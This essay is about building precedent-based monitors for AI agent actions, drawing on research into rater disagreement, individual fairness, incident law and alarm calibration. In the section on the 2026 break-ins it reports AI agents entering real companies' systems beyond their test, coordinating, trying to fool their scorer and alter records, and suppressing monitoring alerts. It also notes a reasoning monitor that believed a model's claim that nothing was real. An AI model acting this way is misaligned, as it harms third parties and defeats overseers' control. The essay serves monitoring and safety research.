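Safe and unsafe labels don't record why people chose them. For *Just a strange pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images along with their prompts. Participants came from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and each reviewed about 50 images. They rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, chose reasons from a list and could add comments.

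People marked one image, generated from the prompt "A secretary sitting on the table", as sexual 19 times, as a stereotype 18 times and as not harmful four times. They largely agreed that it was harmful, but someone who objected to the sexual content would compare it with different images than someone who objected to the stereotype would. A case library that stored only the verdict would lose this difference, so reviewers of agent actions should record which features they based their verdict on.

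People also raised concerns that the listed categories did not cover. Comments mentioned fear 233 times, often about violent images but also about images that people had marked as not harmful. Other comments objected to distorted faces or to pictures that did not match their prompts. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", many people marked the picture as violent because the paint looked like blood. Some commented that they would need to see the prompt to know it wasn't blood, so what reviewers are shown can affect their verdicts as much as their values do.

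On average, people rated the harm to others as greater than the harm to themselves, and the size of the gap varied between groups. A safety team therefore has to decide whether to ask reviewers for their own judgement or for a prediction of other people's, and ask for only one at a time. A third of the participants left no comments and 14% left more than 20 each, so a few reviewers who comment often could make a minority concern look common.

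### Differences between languages

The raters in PluriHarms all lived in the United States and rated prompts in English. A company that works in several languages could compare a monitor's verdicts across them to look for disagreement among its users, but it should interpret any differences cautiously. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) tested five safety classifiers on datasets covering 18 languages and found both disparities between languages and problems in the datasets. A gap between two languages may therefore come from the classifier, faulty test material or a real difference in what people consider harmful.

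The company can distinguish a fault in the similarity measure from a difference in reviewers' views by carefully translating the same agent logs and giving each version to the monitor and to reviewers who speak that language. If the monitor finds different nearest precedents for two versions of the same log, but the reviewers choose the same one, the measure is at fault. If the reviewers also differ, the company should check the translation before concluding that their views differ.

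### When the meaning of safety widens

Two reviewers can also disagree because they judged their cases years apart. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the concept of safety has widened in discussions of AI. They start from a common definition in safety engineering, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.

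They say the concept has expanded in two ways, which psychologists call horizontal and vertical creep. Horizontal creep adds new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and threats to human existence. Vertical creep adds milder harm, such as lesser effects on mental wellbeing. The word "bullying" changed in both ways. In the 1970s it meant intentional and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later included one-off acts, shunning, online abuse and the behaviour of adults at work.

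Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change in AI is an improvement overall. A wider concept can draw attention to neglected harms, but it can also make the word less useful for identifying the worst cases. For a case library, vertical creep mainly changes verdicts, because an action that once seemed too minor to matter may now count as harmful. Horizontal creep can also require new features, because nobody would have recorded whether an agent treated groups of customers unfairly before that was considered a safety question.

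A team should therefore store the date of each verdict and the definition its reviewers used. It can also have current reviewers judge a sample of old cases without seeing the original labels. If verdicts change from harmless to harmful about as often as the reverse, the cause is probably noise, but if nearly all the changes are from harmless to harmful, the standard has probably shifted.

### How institutions classed the 2026 break-ins

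In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had also entered real companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Institutions have since classed these events very differently.

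METR, an independent evaluator, examined the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described three Claude incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models don't behave as intended. The models had been told in the test that they had no internet access, and Anthropic thought they had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation.

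California sued OpenAI in November. The state argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The table compares what the four accounts emphasised.

| | METR | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, September | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| belief that it was a simulation | agents knew the attack was outside their task | the main explanation | partly a product of biased reasoning | not among the main claims |
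| concealment | attempts to fool the scorer and alter records | not emphasised | none found | models hide misbehaviour from monitors |
| motive | learning how the scorer worked | completing the exercise | completing the exercise, recklessly | not among the main claims |
| coordination | central | not emphasised | none found | not among the main claims |
| damage | not investigated in full | access to real credentials and data | serious harm to real systems | danger to the public and to infrastructure |
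| what the account groups together | the attack and a wider effort to cheat on the test | three Claude incidents, apart from OpenAI's | four Claude incidents and milder behaviour in earlier tests | the attack and other incidents at OpenAI |

### Why the groupings differ

Anthropic's change of mind was mostly about facts. Its first account relied on the models' stated beliefs. It later reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third model, used only for research, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the incident. Grouping by stated belief would therefore put Mythos 5 with the research model and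 leave out Opus 4.7.

A monitor could make the same mistake as Anthropic's first account. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A case library should have separate features for what an agent said about its surroundings and for what the evidence showed.

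The accounts of concealment differ partly because they use the word differently. California alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. Greenblatt, who worked on the METR investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer but "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The Hugging Face attack differs from the Claude incidents if hiding evidence from a program counts as concealment, but is much closer to them if only deceiving people counts. California also relies on other events, including OpenAI's report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

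People also disagree when they compare cases for different purposes. METR and Anthropic's September assessment examined how the models behaved, while California is asking what a company should have prevented. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state groups it with more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents during testing. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) instead classes the attack as a data breach, which groups it with many incidents that involved no AI.

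The companies' choices of comparison also suit their interests. OpenAI replied to California that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, which makes its own case look less exceptional. Anthropic's July account distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's partly because Anthropic had found its own through an internal review. How the incidents were found is relevant to how well a company oversees its tests, but not to how alike the models' actions were. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though it called them often unreliable.

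The cases can also be grouped by what the models had permission to do. KQED points out that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to break into another company. The same was true of the Claude models, although Anthropic says their instructions did not state which systems they could attack. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately. It belongs with the others if cases are grouped by unauthorised action on real systems, but not if they are grouped by whether a test was mistakenly connected to the internet.

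A safety team could ask reviewers whether the Mythos 5 incident is more like the Hugging Face attack or the Opus 4.7 incident, first in how the agents behaved and then in how well the company had contained them. On behaviour, reviewers who emphasise coordination would probably choose the Opus 4.7 incident. On containment, many would choose it again because both Claude incidents began with the same kind of misconfiguration, but a reviewer who cares only whether a company let its agents reach outsiders may find the Hugging Face attack just as similar.

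## Deciding whose judgements the monitor follows

Reviewers sometimes still disagree about which cases are alike, even when they have the same facts and have answered the same questions twice. A company then has to decide whose comparisons its monitor should follow. The closest debate is about individual fairness, the principle that systems deciding on loans, university places or bail should treat similar people similarly. Applying this principle also requires a similarity measure, and researchers have argued since 2011 about who should supply it.

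### Similar treatment for similar cases

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, state the principle as a condition:

$$D(Mx,My)\le d(x,y)$$

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. M gives each person a probability for every outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. If there are only two outcomes, D is the difference between their chances of getting the better one. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example with two university applicants who are almost identical, at a distance of 0.01. A system gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is larger than 0.01, so the system breaks the condition.

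For a monitor, x and y are actions, and M gives the chance that the monitor stops each one. Suppose distance is 1 minus weighted overlap, with equal weights. Then N is 0.50 from P and 0.33 from Q, and P is 0.71 from Q. A monitor that always stops P would have to stop N at least half the time and Q at least 29% of the time, although Q was an authorised export. With fixed verdicts, the monitor can satisfy the condition only if it treats P and Q the same way. Fleisher mentions a similar objection from law, where such a rule would forbid a fixed driving age. Random verdicts would also be a poor defence, since an agent could try again. The condition therefore suits a monitor's risk scores better than its verdicts.

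Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They did not trust the company making the decisions to supply it. The company could then use any system that satisfied the condition. For example, one advertiser could look for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit, both using the same measure of creditworthiness. For a monitor, outsiders would decide which actions are alike, and the company would decide how strict to be.

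They also suggested letting users choose from a menu of measures, but were unsure whether it makes sense to apply different measures to different people. They admitted that justifying access to any suitable measure was among the hardest parts of their proposal.

### What the principle leaves open

Fleisher points out that a university that rejects everyone treats similar applicants similarly. A monitor that stops every action also treats similar actions similarly, so requiring such consistency does not protect anyone from excessive caution.

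A more serious objection is that the measure depends on earlier moral judgements. Fleisher compares two admissions systems that both take race into account. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. It predicts accurately who will succeed, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other allows for Black applicants' poorer access to test preparation, so it treats a white applicant who scored 1400 and a Black applicant who scored 1250 as similar. Each system can treat similar applicants alike under its own measure, and the idea of similarity alone can't determine which system is fair. In the same way, two perfectly consistent monitors could disagree about N.

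Fleisher also argues that some values cannot be compared on a single scale. If someone can't choose between two options, and a small improvement to one of them doesn't settle the choice, the options were not equal. For example, a reviewer may be unable to say whether leaking 1,000 patients' records is worse than shutting down a hospital's booking system for an hour, and reducing the leak to 990 patients may not help. Fleisher concludes that no single distance can represent likeness where such values matter. A monitor's builder could respond by keeping separate measures for privacy and disruption, each with its own precedents, and passing an action to a person when the two measures conflict.

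### Asking people for the measure

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, tried to fill the gap with human judgement. An arbiter answers a limited number of questions about a sample of people, and the method extends those answers to others. It assumes that the arbiter knows the field and has no explicit biases. Fleisher objects that people also have biases they are unaware of, and that pooling many judges' answers removes random errors but not shared ones. If nearly every reviewer finds night work suspicious, asking a thousand more will increase the monitor's confidence in that judgement without correcting it.

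The usual methods also leave most comparisons to a formula. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, but acknowledges that no such sample can guarantee fairness for every pair. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a measure from answers to questions of the form "Is N more like P or more like Q?", but still calls finding a suitable measure a long-standing barrier.

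A company may want to use the verdicts it already has. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), which uses data from a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, suggests that past judgements of single cases may be easier to use than new comparisons. Using old verdicts saves work, but it gives authority to the people who made them, and they were judging harm rather than similarity.

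In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) examine who gets to define what is fair. They showed 43 people pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. For each pair, participants could require equal treatment, require that one defendant be treated at least as well as the other, or set no constraint. The answers varied a great deal, and some people's constraints conflicted with accurate prediction much more than others' did. But a small share of the constraints caused most of the difficulty, so a safety team that finds that its groups disagree widely should look for the few comparisons responsible before concluding that their views are incompatible.

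In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) separates the question of which people are alike from the question of how differently a system may treat people who are alike. Other studies tend to merge the two. For each of two groups of defendants, one African-American and one Caucasian, ten annotators judged how alike the defendants were in 500 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.55 for one group and 0.51 for the other. Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how much the risk scores of similar defendants could acceptably differ. By one calculation, the typical limits were 0.039 and 0.063, but the evidence was too weak to establish a difference between the two groups of respondents. A monitor's reviewers might likewise agree that a new action resembles a past case but disagree about how far apart their risk scores can be.

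The cards that Shah's annotators saw left out race. Omitting it may well be right, but it means the researcher chose some of the features before anyone judged likeness. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) gives people a way to challenge such choices by showing them pairs that a measure rates as highly similar but that received very different risk scores. If people call the difference fair, the measure has probably used the wrong features. A company could show customers two actions that its measure rates as nearly identical, one stopped and one allowed, and ask whether the difference is fair.

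### Binding a group to its own past decisions

A group's past decisions can also guide a monitor. Chen and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Case Law Grounding* on content moderation, where different communities want different things. In their method, an off-the-shelf embedding retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one. A person or a language model then rules out those that differ from it in an important way, and the verdict follows from the remaining precedents.

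Five groups took part. Three were Reddit communities, whose members decided whether to keep or remove comments. The other two were recruited online and rated how toxic posts were. One was made up of people who had been targets of toxic content, and the other of people who had only seen it. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over decisions based on written guidelines.

| Group | People | Language model |
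|---|---|---|
| had seen toxic content but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| had seen it and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Chen and Zhang suspect that the last community differed because its moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases, so precedents have less to clarify.

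After choosing the precedents, the people in the study also gave their own verdicts. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. The same people apparently did better on the same cases when they decided only which cases were alike and let the past decisions determine the verdict. The reverse was true in AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. A company should therefore try both methods on its own cases before it makes precedents binding.

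Accuracy here means agreement with the group's recorded judgements, so the method reproduces the group's mistakes as well as its values. Three parties share authority over the monitor's judgements. The group supplies the verdicts, the reviewer decides which ones apply, and the makers of the embedding influence which 15 cases the reviewer sees. Fewer cases were sometimes enough, but accuracy was unpredictable with only one to three.

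### Experts, the public and the choice of features

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different division of labour. To guide how an AI system answers legal questions, the researchers started with 33 cases, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts named the features that affected which kind of answer was appropriate. A language model then wrote new versions of each case by varying one feature at a time. In the proposed final step, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful the possible answers were.

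In one case, the owner of a mobile game company asks for a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know whether children played the games, where the company operated and whether its advertisers also collected data. Few members of the public would have thought of all three, but most people can judge whether the answer should change if the players are children. For N, security experts might name the source of the credential and the destination of the data, and customers would judge cases in which these differ.

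Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects to having experts choose the features first, because the public can then judge only the differences that the experts thought mattered, and groups with no experts taking part may never have their concerns tested. Caputo argues that the features should be open to public deliberation if a system will use them to govern people.

Caputo's alternative starts with principles that members of the public choose. A language model writes cases that test those principles, and people judge the cases and explain their answers. People who chose different principles may still agree about a case, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, one customer might care about privacy and another about obeying rules, but both might say an agent should ask before using a credential nobody issued to it.

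This would make the choice of features more open, but someone would still have to choose. Caputo hopes that the relevant kinds of likeness will emerge as the model works through the possible cases, but the ugly duckling theorem suggests otherwise, because there is no neutral order in which to vary the cases. A model asked to vary N might change the hour, the file format or the customer's country, and each choice would shape what people noticed. Without experts, much of their influence would pass to the model. It would be better to let experts propose features, let the public add to the list, and publish the features that neither group included.

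### The case for and against each candidate

The monitor's developer may see incidents from many customers, including kinds of failure that no single customer has met, and it can correct the measure quickly. But it also has a product to sell and a reputation to protect, and companies involved in the 2026 break-ins favoured comparisons that suited them. Caputo adds that principles written by small groups in AI laboratories represent few of the people the systems affect.

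Domain experts know which facts change the meaning of an action, such as whether a password was shared or stolen. They are less reliable on how much each harm matters. According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), experts in AI fairness tend to rely on statistics about whole groups because these are practical to calculate, while the people affected put more emphasis on how a system treats individuals. Security experts could similarly judge a monitor by its overall error rate, which reflects little of the harm to a customer whose records leaked.

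Only the organisation that deploys the agent knows which credentials it issued and which tasks it assigned. The organisation also has to answer for what its agents do. But it bears the burden of every false alarm, while much of the harm from a leak falls on its customers, so it has a reason to prefer a measure that makes risky but profitable work look ordinary. The organisation should therefore supply the facts about permission, but it shouldn't decide alone how much weight to give them.

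The people who would bear the harm have the strongest claim to say how serious it is. Jung and colleagues cite philosophers who hold that the people affected, together with experts who know the context, are the best judges of what is fair. But in existing studies, people mostly judge single outcomes or choose from ready-made measures, and *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* reports that they want measures of their own. The people affected are also hard to consult. Many don't know that a company holds their data, they may not understand what an unissued credential allows, and they disagree with each other. A panel of customers could still judge plainly written cases, such as whether sending their records to the wrong supplier is closer to theft or to a clerical error.

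Public authorities can represent people whom no company would invite to a panel, and their decisions are open to public challenge. But authorities have to write general definitions for many systems, and those definitions may not fit the cases a particular monitor handles.

### How the law chooses features

Laws on reporting AI incidents show what happens when a public authority chooses the features. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, a duty that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* dates from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of these results:

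- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list contains only consequences. It leaves out the agent's credential, assignment and log, although these distinguish N from P and Q. If the agents were part of a high-risk system, P might be reportable because stealing customer data can breach data protection law. Whether N is reportable would depend on whether the unissued credential made the export unlawful.

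DLA Piper says that many of the terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the confusion. The European Commission has published draft guidance with clearer definitions and practical examples. According to Hunton, an incident or malfunction under this guidance may include a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. In effect, the Commission is adding examples to a general rule because companies can't tell from the rule alone which events are alike. A separate duty in the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, covers general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so the duty to report depends on the type of system as well as the harm.

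California chose different features. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, covers the most advanced models. Critical safety incidents under the act include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, that results in death or injury. They also include a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. California therefore counts some deception before any harm occurs, which the European definition does not mention. But P's deleted log would probably not qualify, because an ordinary theft of customer data is far less serious than a catastrophe.

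Neither definition would settle N, and a company that used either as its only measure would miss many thefts. The definitions work better as a minimum. Any past case that meets a legal definition should be in the library as a harmful precedent, and the monitor should not clear a new action that meets one just because it resembles a harmless case.

### When the model decides by default

A company that uses a ready-made embedding and fills its library with a model's verdicts lets an AI model decide which actions are alike, perhaps without ever choosing to. There are reasonable arguments for this. A model can compare millions of actions without getting tired. Caputo notes that using one model throughout would make judgements fairly predictable, while human reviewers interpret the same words differently. Precedents also helped language models more than they helped people in most of Chen and Zhang's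 groups.

Those models, however, followed human decisions. When a model also supplies the verdicts, nothing in the system ties them to what anyone else thinks. Yang found that such unchecked verdicts are often wrong, and even a more accurate model would have to interpret words such as "harmful" for itself. Caputo cites Anthropic researchers who trained a model on the single principle of doing what is good for humanity and warned that its interpretation would depend on culture, language and era. If the agent and the monitor use the same model, they may also miss the same problems.

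A model can still describe actions, find candidate precedents and draft verdicts without having the final say, as long as people review a sample of its comparisons and the team records which verdicts came from a model. Testing the embedding against the reviewers' comparisons also helps keep the choices of the embedding's developer from outweighing those of the reviewers.

### Combining several measures

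If several parties have a fair claim, the company needs a rule for combining their measures. Suppose the sales team gives every feature equal weight, so that N has an overlap of 0.50 with P. The security team gives the unissued credential a weight of 3, which raises the overlap to 0.625. A panel of customers measures the proportion of P's features that N shares, which is 0.75. All three set the alarm threshold at 0.60.

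| The monitor raises an alarm if | Result for N | What the rule protects |
|---|---|---|
| any score reaches 0.60 | alarm | a party that sees a danger the others miss |
| most scores reach 0.60 | alarm, by two to one | the decision from one unusual party |
| the average reaches 0.60 | alarm, at 0.625 | parties with strong views |
| every score reaches 0.60 | no alarm | ordinary work from needless stops |

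Requiring unanimity can make the monitor more permissive or stricter, depending on whether the parties must agree to stop an action or to allow it. If all three must agree before the monitor stops an action, the sales team alone can let N through. If all three must agree before the monitor allows an action, the customers alone can stop N. It makes sense to require unanimity to allow actions that could cause irreversible harm, and to require it to stop actions that could cause only minor inconvenience.

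Majority voting is harder for one party to manipulate, but the same party can lose every vote. Caputo sees this problem in an Anthropic experiment in which about a thousand people proposed and voted on principles for a model. The majority's principles then applied to everyone, including people who strongly disagreed. Caputo recommends higher-level principles that protect minorities, as constitutional rights do. The company could let majorities decide most of a monitor's cases but give customers a veto over actions that send their data outside.

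An average reflects how strongly each party feels, so it also rewards exaggeration. If the sales team reported 0 instead of 0.50, the average would fall from 0.625 to 0.46 and the alarm would not sound. This would not change a majority vote, because the sales team had already voted against the alarm. Averaging also wrongly treats the three scores as if they were on the same scale.

The average for N equals the security team's score only by coincidence. If N's agent also performs the four harmless steps from the earlier example, the three scores become 0.30, 0.42 and 0.75, and their average, 0.49, matches none of them.

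Averaging can even choose a precedent that no party thinks is closest. Suppose two teams compare a new action with three precedents:

| | Precedent A | Precedent B | Precedent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| team 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| team 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A monitor that copied the verdict on the nearest case would follow C. Following C might be a sensible compromise, since it is both teams' second choice. But if A and B are harmful for different reasons and C is harmless, the monitor would allow an action that both teams wanted to stop. When the parties give different reasons for the same verdict, combining their verdicts is safer than combining their scores.

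Jung and colleagues keep the disagreements visible by weighting each constraint by the share of people who hold it, then limiting the total amount by which the system breaks the constraints. Suppose eight out of ten people say that a monitor should stop N at least as often as another action, but it stops N 40% of the time and the other action 90% of the time. If the company tolerates a gap of 10 points, the excess is 0.4, which adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the total. If only two people held that view, it would add 0.08. Breaking a minority's constraint therefore adds less to the total than breaking a majority's by the same amount, but it still counts towards the limit.

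A company could instead try to respect every group's judgement that two cases are alike. Shah shows that this can change the risk scores more than following any one group would. Suppose four cases have risk scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and similar cases must have scores within 1/6 of each other. One group says that the first two cases are alike and that the last two are alike. The monitor can satisfy this group by moving each score by 1/12. Another group says only that the middle two are alike, and the monitor can satisfy this group by moving those two scores by 1/12 each. But to satisfy both groups, all three gaps must shrink to 1/6. The scores become 1/4, 5/12, 7/12 and 3/4, so the outer two move by 1/4, three times as far as any score had to move to satisfy either group alone.

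Shah proves that for a chain of n cases, satisfying all the standards together can require a change up to n − 1 times as large as the most demanding standard requires alone. Such a change moves the clearly harmless and clearly harmful cases towards the middle, so the monitor becomes less able to tell them apart. Shah treats any combination of different communities' rules as a further moral choice. The company should make that choice before it sees what result each rule would give for N, and should record who made it.

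## Setting the alarm threshold, testing the measure and hearing appeals

The new action, N, scores 0.50, 0.625 or 0.75 for similarity to the harmful precedent, P, depending on whose measure the company adopts. A score of 0.75 means that N has three quarters of P's features, not that it has a 75% chance of being harmful. To convert any of these scores into a probability of harm, the company has to find out how often actions with that score turn out to be harmful.

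### Turning scores into probabilities

A monitor is calibrated if about 5% of the actions it rates as 5% likely to be harmful are harmful, and likewise for other ratings. To calibrate a similarity measure, a safety team can sort recent actions into bands by score and have people label a random sample from each band. The share of a sample labeled harmful estimates the probability that an action in that band is harmful.

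Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, 100 of them harmful, and the true figures are these:

| Highest similarity to a harmful precedent | Actions | Harmful | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 9,594 | 55 | 0.57% |
| below 0.70 | 989,906 | 5 | 0.0005% |

About 92% of the actions here that closely resemble a past theft are harmless, because thefts are rare and many look almost the same as harmless actions.

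Random samples work well in the top band but poorly in the bottom one. If reviewers label 3,000 low-scoring actions and find no harm, they can conclude only that the rate of harmful actions is probably below 0.1%, which still allows about 990 missed ones. So the team also needs staged attacks.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measures calibration by the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated confidence and actual results over all the bands. For a monitor's probabilities of harm, it is

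$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{stated}_k-\text{observed}_k\bigr|$$

where n_k is the number of actions in band k and n is the total. This average can hide the errors that matter most. If the monitor rated the top band as 95% likely to be harmful instead of 8%, but got the other two bands right, the error would be only 0.0005 × 0.87 = 0.0004. The team should check each band separately.

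It should also recalibrate whenever it changes the library, the weights or the model. An early version of Yang's monitor took the more severe of two verdicts, one from written rules and one from a language model, and false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the later version, the model's verdict replaces the rules' verdict only when the model's confidence is high enough. On 630 test actions, this cut misses from 6.1% to 0.9%, with false alarms at 2.1%, but the right confidence threshold differed between model providers.

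### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. If the monitor stops the action, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If it allows the action, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Stopping is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 1%. The monitor should then stop actions in the top band, at 8%, and allow those in the middle band, at 0.57%.

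People can agree about which cases are alike and still disagree about how bad a leak is compared with a needless delay. The sales team and the customers could agree on every comparison, and on the figure of 0.57%, but disagree about whether to stop the actions in the middle band. If the customers think a leak is 999 times as bad as a needless delay, their threshold is 0.1% and the monitor should stop those actions too.

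The harm from a mistake also depends on the action and on what the alarm does. A leak is harder to undo than a misplaced file, so exports need a lower threshold. Yang's monitor can warn, pass an action to a person or block it. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken block, so the threshold for a warning can be lower.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company raises an alarm at any score of 0.70 or more. The monitor then catches 95 of the 100 harmful actions (95%) and raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones (1%). Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

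Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on the costs. The table counts a false alarm as 1.

| Alarm at | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 99 | Total cost if a miss costs 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no score | 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
| 0.90 or more | 460 | 60 | 6,400 | 60,400 |
| 0.70 or more | 9,999 | 5 | 10,494 | 14,994 |

At a cost of 99, the monitor with 95% detection is slightly worse than no monitor, but at 999 it is by far the best choice.

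A test set with many harmful cases hides this problem. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless actions, the same monitor would raise 95 true alarms and about one false one, so 99% of its alarms would be right. Even a monitor that has learned nothing can have a high share of correct alarms on such a test set. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode, a feature that lets Anthropic's coding agent work without asking its user to approve each step. Auto mode blocked 49 actions, of which 27 (55%) were dangerous. But 56% of all the actions in the test were dangerous, so blocking at random would have been right about as often. The figures are rough because a language model supplied most of the labels, with some human checks.

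### False alarms and review load in practice

Claude Code's auto mode judges actions by written criteria instead of precedents, but false alarms and misses trade off in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in real use and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower check of the actions the filter flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At those rates, the company with a million actions would get about 4,000 false alarms and 83 true ones. The 17% figure is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

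A lower alarm threshold is justified when false alarms cause little disruption. Anthropic limits the disruption by telling a blocked agent the reason so that it can look for a safer way, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and the reviewing model denied seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

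Alarms that go to people take more work to handle. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flagged records from one incident would take 100 weeks, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency. OpenAI's internal monitor seems to raise far fewer alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, from tens of millions of records, and that deliberate tests caused many of those alerts. The two companies count different things, so these figures don't show whose monitor is more accurate.

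Automated filtering is hard to avoid when harm is very rare. In its September review of the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and a Claude model then examined the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe, or one such incident for every 2.3 million flagged records. An earlier scan of 141,000 records had found only three, because the search that selected those records had missed others with internet access.

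Monitors also miss harmful actions in traffic they don't check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, lists some internal traffic of which Anthropic monitored only 0.2%. A monitor that checks 0.2% of harmful actions and detects 95% of those it checks catches about two in every thousand.

### When reviewers stop looking

The cost formula assumes that an alarm prevents the harm, but a tired reviewer may approve the action anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.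 Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with more at stake might do better.

If reviewers stop a share r of the harmful actions that reach them, the threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+r\times\text{cost of a miss}}$$

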